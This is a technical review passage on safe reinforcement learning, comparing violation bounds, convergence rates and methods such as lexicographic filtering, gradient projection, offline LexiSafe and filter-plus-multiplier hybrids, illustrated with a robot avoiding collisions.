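Bounds with the same growth rate can have very different constants. The bound by Stradi and colleagues contains the factor H³ and counts each position at each time step as a separate state. For the room with 100 positions, it falls below the obvious maximum only after about 2.6 trillion crossings, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The method needs far less computation than optimistic planning, but its guarantee is much weaker for any realistic amount of training.

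A bound of V on total violations also limits the number of bad episodes, since at most V/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. Müller and colleagues point out that training with a slightly lower limit can therefore keep most episodes within the original one. With a √K bound, lowering the limit by K^(−1/4) leaves at most about K^(3/4) unsafe episodes. In a run of a million episodes, lowering the limit by about 0.03 would leave at most about 3% of episodes over the original limit, if the constants are close to 1.

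### Does the policy itself settle?

Last-iterate convergence means that the latest policy approaches the best policy that satisfies the constraints, so the agent doesn't have to pick a policy at random from its history. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) proves this for two methods that update the policy and multiplier together. One adds damping terms like those above and converges slowly. The other uses earlier gradients to correct each step, and its error shrinks by a constant factor per update.

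*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares such results by the number of policy-gradient calculations needed to come within ε of the best reward and of the constraint limit. The damped method from 2023 needs about 1/ε⁶. The other method needs only about ln(1/ε), but Lu and colleagues object that this rate depends on constants that may be unbounded. Both results cover a single constraint and assume that an episode can start in any state. Müller and colleagues' method requires neither condition but needs 1/ε¹⁰ calculations.

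Lu and colleagues improve this to about 1/ε^3.5 for a method that updates the policy once per multiplier step. They describe this as the fastest rate for a primal-dual method without the assumption about starting states. If the method nearly solves the policy problem before each multiplier step, the rate is about 1/ε². Halving the error then takes 4 times as much computation, compared with 11 times for the single-update method and 1,024 times for the 2024 method.

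None of these rates limits violations during exploration. Lu and colleagues' main theorems assume exact gradients, which in practice requires already knowing the environment. To reach the 1/ε^3.5 rate, the method also starts by training a policy almost to completion with the multiplier at zero. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot would start by training with no penalty for collisions.

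### What the theorem for lexicographic filtering leaves out

For filtering, the central result is Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues. Their algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

1. There are finitely many states and actions.
2. All rewards and costs are bounded.
3. The discount factors are below 1, or every policy eventually ends the episode.
4. The learning rates for each action in each state add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.
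5. The tolerance is above zero but smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' values in the same state.

Skalse and colleagues call the fifth condition quite strong, because a designer usually cannot know that difference in advance. Read literally, the condition also excludes ties, because the safety values of two perfectly safe actions differ by zero, and no positive tolerance is smaller than that. Without ties, only one action would pass the safety filter, so reward would never affect the choice. The condition makes more sense if it covers only actions whose values differ.

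The theorem gives no convergence rate and no bound on violations. An agent could collide in each of its first billion episodes without contradicting it. The bound on how slack adds up also applies only in the limit.

The fourth condition requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including the unsafe ones. The agent therefore takes infinitely many unsafe actions, although a falling exploration rate can make their number grow very slowly. But if the agent rarely tries an unsafe action, that action's safety value takes extremely long to become accurate, and the theorem doesn't limit how often inaccurate values lead the agent to choose unsafe actions.

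### Finite-time results for ranked objectives

Research on lexicographic bandits provides bounds for finite amounts of training. A bandit problem has a single state, in which the agent chooses repeatedly among the same actions, and no choice affects what comes later. Regret for the top objective measures how much worse each choice is than the safest action. It is never negative, so good choices can't cancel out bad ones. If the safest action meets the cost limit, the total regret is also an upper bound on the total violation during training.

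Hüyük and Tekin (2019) show in *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* that if an agent knows the average result of the best action for each objective, or a value close to it, its total expected regret stays below a fixed amount however long it learns. The same holds when any result above a set level is good enough, as with a threshold filter. The fixed amount is above zero because the agent still has to learn which action attains these results. Without prior knowledge, their bound grows more slowly than the number of choices the agent makes.

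*Beyond the Lower Bound* (Xue, Wan and colleagues, 2025) presents algorithms that remove actions one by one. The simpler algorithm tries every action, keeps a range of plausible values for each, and drops an action once it is clearly worse than the best on safety. It compares the remaining actions on reward only after this safety step. It must be given in advance the number of actions tied for best at each stage.

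An action that is worse by Δ on safety takes about 1/Δ² tries to rule out. Each try adds Δ to the total violation, so the action contributes about 1/Δ overall. An action that is only slightly unsafe can therefore do more harm in total than a very dangerous one. Even for an action that is worse by 0.5, the algorithm's formula guarantees removal only after about 3,900 tries, given four actions, two objectives and an allowed error probability of 5%. The formula allows for fairly noisy results, and costs between 0 and 1 would permit a narrower range. The lexicographic filter in the earlier example removed an action after four collisions, but with no guarantee that it was right.

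The second algorithm by Xue and colleagues uses all objectives from the start. It can drop an action early if the action is clearly worse on reward, provided there is a limit on how much reward an action can gain for each unit of safety it gives up. Its bound is better than the best possible bound for an agent that sees only one objective. The improvement comes from actions that do worse on lower-ranked objectives too, so an unsafe shortcut that earns more reward than the safe route is no easier to rule out.

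These results don't apply directly to a robot crossing a room, where a bad turn may cause a collision several steps later and the value of an action depends on what the robot does next.

### From tables to neural networks

Most of the proofs for CMDPs depend on counting how often the agent has tried each action in each state. A robot that sees through a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so its counts would stay near zero and its ranges of plausible costs would never narrow. Lu and colleagues extend their theory to simple policies built from fixed features of the state, but not to deep networks. The features must be accurate enough that the approximation error is at most proportional to ε⁴, which is 0.0001 when ε is 0.1.

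Spoor and colleagues note that, in practice, automatic multiplier updates give no guarantee about the cost limit. Designers can still borrow ideas from the proofs, such as a leaking multiplier or a penalty that jumps as soon as the estimated cost is too high, but they have to test whether these reduce violations.

The negative results apply to deep networks because the two-button argument covers any learner, and the lower bound for a gradually rising multiplier depends only on the multiplier's update rule. A network can do better on the two buttons only if it has information from elsewhere, such as the recorded collisions in the Recovery RL experiments or a resemblance between the new button and one it has already pressed.

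## Can the two approaches be combined?

A designer can combine the two approaches by using a Lagrange multiplier, instead of a filter, to enforce the ranking of safety above reward. A rule that changes the direction of each policy update can also enforce this ranking. Alternatively, a filter can work alongside a multiplier, blocking individual dangerous actions while the multiplier controls the total cost of an episode.

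### A ranking enforced by a multiplier

Besides their filtering algorithm, Skalse and colleagues developed policy-based lexicographic algorithms, which adjust the policy's parameters directly instead of comparing the values of all actions. The algorithm lowers the cost until it stops improving, and a multiplier then holds it near that level while the reward improves. With safety first and reward second, the updates are:

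θ ← θ + η₂ ∇J(π) − (η₁ + λη₂) ∇J_C(π)

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_C(π) − C − ε))

Here η₁ and η₂ are the policy's step sizes for safety and reward, α is the step size for the multiplier λ, C is the cost at which safety levelled off, and ε is a small margin. The sum C + ε replaces the cost limit d. If the robot's cost levels off at 2 collisions per crossing and ε is 0.5, λ rises whenever the average exceeds 2.5 collisions.

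This multiplier can lag like any other. While safety is still improving, the algorithm keeps resetting C to the current cost, so the bracket equals −ε and λ stays at zero. Once safety stops improving, λ rises only after the measured cost exceeds C + ε. The convergence proof also assumes a slow multiplier, as the proof for RCPO does.

The term η₁ reduces the problem. After dividing the policy update by η₂, each unit of cost carries a penalty of η₁/η₂ + λ. If η₁ is ten times η₂, the penalty is 10 from the first update, when a plain Lagrangian method would usually have none. If holding the cost down takes a penalty of 12, λ only has to reach 2. By the earlier lower bound, the measured excesses over C + ε must then sum to at least 2/α instead of 12/α. But no penalty helps until the agent has learned which actions cause collisions.

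The algorithm can also set its target too early. If the cost levels off at 15 for a while because the robot has not yet found a better route, C becomes 15 and the multiplier enforces that limit.

In the CartSafe task, where a cart has to stay inside a safe region, Skalse and colleagues found that their two policy-based algorithms, LA2C and LPPO, reduced cost more than the filter did but earned less reward.

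### Changing the direction of the update

Gradient projection compares the direction that improves reward fastest with the direction that improves safety fastest. If they conflict, it removes the part of the reward update that would reduce safety. It has no multiplier that must grow first, so the correction applies from the first conflicting update.

The simplest version permits any update within 90° of the safety gradient. Tercan and Prabhu object that this protects safety only if the steps are infinitely small. A walker on the side of a round hill who takes a straight step at right angles to the uphill direction ends up slightly lower. Tercan and Prabhu therefore permit only updates within 90° − Δ of the safety gradient, where the designer chooses Δ. The permitted directions form a cone around the gradient, and a larger Δ makes the cone narrower.

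For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, the safety gradient is (0, 1), and the reward gradient is (3, −4). The table shows how fast reward and safety change at the start of each update.

| Rule | Direction of the update | Change in reward | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | (3, −4) | 25 | −4 |
| Δ = 0° | (3, 0) | 9 | 0 |
| Δ = 10° | (2.2, 0.4) | 5.1 | +0.4 |

Using the cone sacrifices some reward for a safety margin. In this example, if Δ exceeds about 37°, no direction in the cone improves reward.

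Tercan and Prabhu's algorithm first improves only safety until safety reaches a threshold, and then improves reward within the cone. They prove that safety does not fall during the second stage if the objectives are smooth and concave and the steps are small enough. Neural network policies do not generally meet these conditions. The gradients are also noisy estimates, taken from a single episode in their experiments, and they suspect that the method is sensitive to this noise.

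They tested it on mazes that defeat thresholded Q-learning. When avoiding bad tiles came first and speed second, 7 of 10 training runs found a policy that succeeded in 90% of 100 episodes. When reaching the goal came first and avoiding bad tiles second, only 4 of 10 did. They do not report how often the agent hit bad tiles during training. In the successful run they illustrate for the first task, the agent rarely met the safety objective at the start, so projection did not prevent early violations.

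Results from another task also support using a cone. The agent had to find a particular fruit in a branching tree, with six objectives to satisfy. Projection failed with Δ = 0° but succeeded with a suitable positive Δ, although these results are averages of only three runs.

### Projection with several ranked objectives

*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends projection to longer rankings and avoids hand-set thresholds. It uses Dykstra's algorithm to find the update closest to the gradient of the lowest-ranked objective, among updates that do not oppose the gradient of any higher-ranked one. The algorithm corrects for one higher-ranked objective at a time and repeats until the update opposes none of their gradients. With three objectives, this took about 0.9 milliseconds, compared with 18 to 27 for general-purpose solvers, but the advantage disappeared at about 100 objectives.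 A designer who ranks only safety and reward gains little from the algorithm, because a single formula gives the update.

The second addition matters more for safety. A projected update is often at right angles to the safety gradient, so safety stops improving. LPPG-RL therefore chooses at random, before each update, how many objectives to include, starting from the top of the ranking. With only safety and reward, about half of the updates would improve only safety.

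Qiu and colleagues compared LPPG-RL with LPPO and with Tercan and Prabhu's projection method, LPA. An agent had to stay on a square map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal behind it, in that order of importance. The table shows average scores over ten runs, after a million training steps.

| Method | Staying on the map (best 100) | Avoiding the obstacle (best 0) | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
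| LPA | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| LPPO | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG-RL without the random draw | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG-RL | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Given the obstacle's size and the agent's top speed, one straight pass through the obstacle's middle incurs a penalty of about 20, so the LPPO and LPA agents seem to have driven through it in nearly every episode. Qiu and colleagues explain that the obstacle score reached its threshold early in training, so both methods began optimizing for the goal and never learned to go around the obstacle. In two further tasks with a second goal, LPA avoided the obstacle but LPPO still did not, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to LPPO's sensitivity to its multiplier settings. Only the full version of LPPG-RL completed every objective in all three tasks.

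But LPPG-RL did slightly worse on the top-ranked objective, staying on the map. It scored 96 to 98, while LPPO scored 100 each time. Leaving the map ends the episode, so some of LPPG-RL's episodes ended early. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to remaining exploration noise. In a simulated humanoid task, LPPG-RL also scored lower than standard PPO on staying upright, the first priority (543 against 571), but higher on moving forward (108 against 62). Qiu and colleagues suggest that the lower score on staying upright comes from the random draw, which leaves only part of the training for the first priority.

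These scores describe finished policies. Qiu and colleagues say their method achieves zero constraint violation, but their snapshots show the agent crossing the obstacle and leaving the map after 10,000 steps. It found routes clear of the obstacle only between 30,000 and 80,000 steps. They give no total for the violations before that.

Their convergence theorem has a gap at the same point. It limits the policy's step size to at most

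2 g·d / (L‖d‖²),

where g is the gradient of a higher-ranked objective, d is the update direction and L measures curvature. When reward conflicts with safety, the projected update is at right angles to the safety gradient, so g·d is zero and the theorem permits no step at all. The cone avoids this problem by keeping g·d above zero.

### Learning safety first from recordings

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a lexicographic order with offline learning, which uses only recorded experience and so causes no new violations during training. The first phase of training lowers the policy's cost, and the second raises its reward while a multiplier penalises actions with a high estimated cost. Both phases keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, where the estimates are more reliable.

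Yang and colleagues compared LexiSafe with five other offline methods on 12 simulated tasks. They trained five agents per task and ran the finished policies for 250 episodes in total. The table shows the number of tasks in which each method's average cost was below the limit. Rewards are on a task-specific scale, and costs are fractions of the limit. The averages are for the seven tasks in Bullet Safety Gym, one of the two test suites.

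| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 12 of 12 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| LSPC-O | 12 of 12 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| FISOR | 12 of 12 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| BC-Safe | 9 of 12 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| CPQ | 7 of 12 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| COptiDICE | 4 of 12 | 0.53 | 2.32 |

LexiSafe earned the most reward but came closer to the cost limit than the two other methods that always met it. This is acceptable if the goal is only to stay within a fixed limit, but a designer who wants as little harm as possible would choose FISOR.

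A second version of LexiSafe handles several ranked costs. In a driving simulator, it first reduced crashes, then speeding, and only then increased reward. When Yang and colleagues swapped the ranking of the two costs, the agent learned to control speeding before crashes. Agents trained on a weighted sum did not become comparably safe, even with the weight on crashes raised to 5,000.

Offline training postpones the risk until the robot starts to drive. If nobody drove through the left side of the room in the recordings, the agent has no evidence about the furniture there. Yang and colleagues bound the cost of the policy from the safety phase by the limit plus an error term, which grows with

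√K / ((1 − γ)² √N).

Here N is the number of recorded steps and K measures how much the policy's behaviour differs from the recordings. If the robot spends 10% of its time in a doorway that makes up 0.1% of the recordings, K is at least 100 and the error term is at least ten times as large as with perfect coverage. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.995, a million recorded steps and perfect coverage, the expression is still 40, before counting the size of the network. The bound also covers only the policy from the safety phase, but the robot will run the policy from the reward phase.

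The multiplier has a related weakness because it depends on an estimate of the policy's cost. Yang and colleagues suggest making that estimate from random batches of recordings. If a designer averages the recorded costs, the result describes whoever drove the robot during the recordings, not the new policy. Suppose those drivers averaged 4 collisions against a limit of 10. The multiplier would fall to zero even if the new policy averaged 15. A learned estimate of the new policy's cost would avoid this only if it were accurate.

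Any collisions a real robot had in the recordings also count as harm, and an agent that keeps learning after deployment has to explore again.

### A filter for single actions, a multiplier for the total

A filter checks individual actions and a multiplier responds to whole episodes, so each can address risks that the other misses. The multiplier can correct for small risks that the filter permits but that add up over an episode, and the filter can block a very dangerous action in a rarely visited state.

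In a hybrid of the two, the agent could choose the permitted action with the highest value of

Q_R(s, a) + λ Q_S(s, a),

and update λ from the measured cost of its episodes. The next table applies this rule to the earlier example with four actions, where "forward" has a safety value of −0.60 and a reward value of 9. The threshold is −0.3.

| λ | Multiplier alone | Filter and multiplier |
|---|---|---|
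| 0 | Forward | Left |
| 5 | Forward | Left |
| 10 | Left | Left |
| 30 | Right | Right |
| 80 | Stop | Stop |

With a multiplier alone, the robot can drive forward until λ passes about 5.7. The filter blocks "forward" immediately if the safety values are accurate. A filter alone would choose "left" forever, whereas the hybrid becomes more careful if the episode total is too high. In the first episodes of training, though, neither part of the hybrid protects the robot, because λ is zero and the safety critic is untrained.

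Two of the methods from 2020, SQRL by Srinivasan and colleagues and the conservative safety critic by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, already combine a filter with a multiplier. The failure figures reported for them do not separate the filter's effect from the multiplier's.

### What the multiplier learns behind a filter

A hybrid normally updates its multiplier using only the actions the robot carries out, so the update omits the cost of actions the filter blocked. This can slow the multiplier's adjustment considerably. In the earlier one-variable example, the cost limit is 1 and λ has to reach 3. A filter that removes the most dangerous actions might cap every policy's cost at 1.5.

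| Method | Highest cost | Policies over the limit by more than 0.05 | Training violation total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier alone | 2.75 | 6 | 6.7 |
| Filter, with λ updated from the actual cost | 1.5 | 14 | 6.2 |
| Filter, with λ updated from the cost of the proposed actions | 1.5 | 6 | 2.8 |

In the second row, the filter cuts the largest excess from 1.75 to 0.5 but hardly changes the total. With a step size of 0.5, λ still needs 6 units of measured violation to reach 3, and the filter lets through at most 0.5 per update, so the violations are smaller but last longer. A PID-controlled multiplier would also react less strongly, because its proportional term responds to the current excess, which the filter reduces.

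In the third row, both the policy and the multiplier learn from the estimated results of the policy's proposed actions, including blocked ones. The multiplier then rises as fast as it would without a filter, while the robot incurs only the filtered cost. This requires a safety critic that accurately predicts the cost of actions the robot never takes. The version of SQRL in the Recovery RL experiments comes close to this, since its multiplier responds to predicted risk.

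A very effective filter can also keep the multiplier from rising. Suppose the policy's own choices would cause 35 collisions per crossing, but the filter prevents 27 of them. The remaining 8 are below the limit of 10, so λ stays at zero and the policy never learns to avoid the 27 that the filter prevents. If the designer later removes the filter, or the critic fails in a new room, those collisions happen. Adding a small penalty for every blocked action would give the policy a reason to stop proposing them.

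The opposite problem arises when an overcautious critic improves. It starts to permit actions it used to block, and the cost rises above the limit. λ then has to climb from zero, so the overshoot comes late in training instead of at the start.

Making the filter stricter may not lower the final cost. If the multiplier λ has settled above zero, the average cost is at the limit. A stricter filter pushes the cost below the limit for a while, so λ falls and the policy takes more of the risks that the filter still permits. The robot then has fewer dangerous moments but more minor collisions, and its average cost returns to the limit of 10 unless the remaining actions can no longer produce that much cost.
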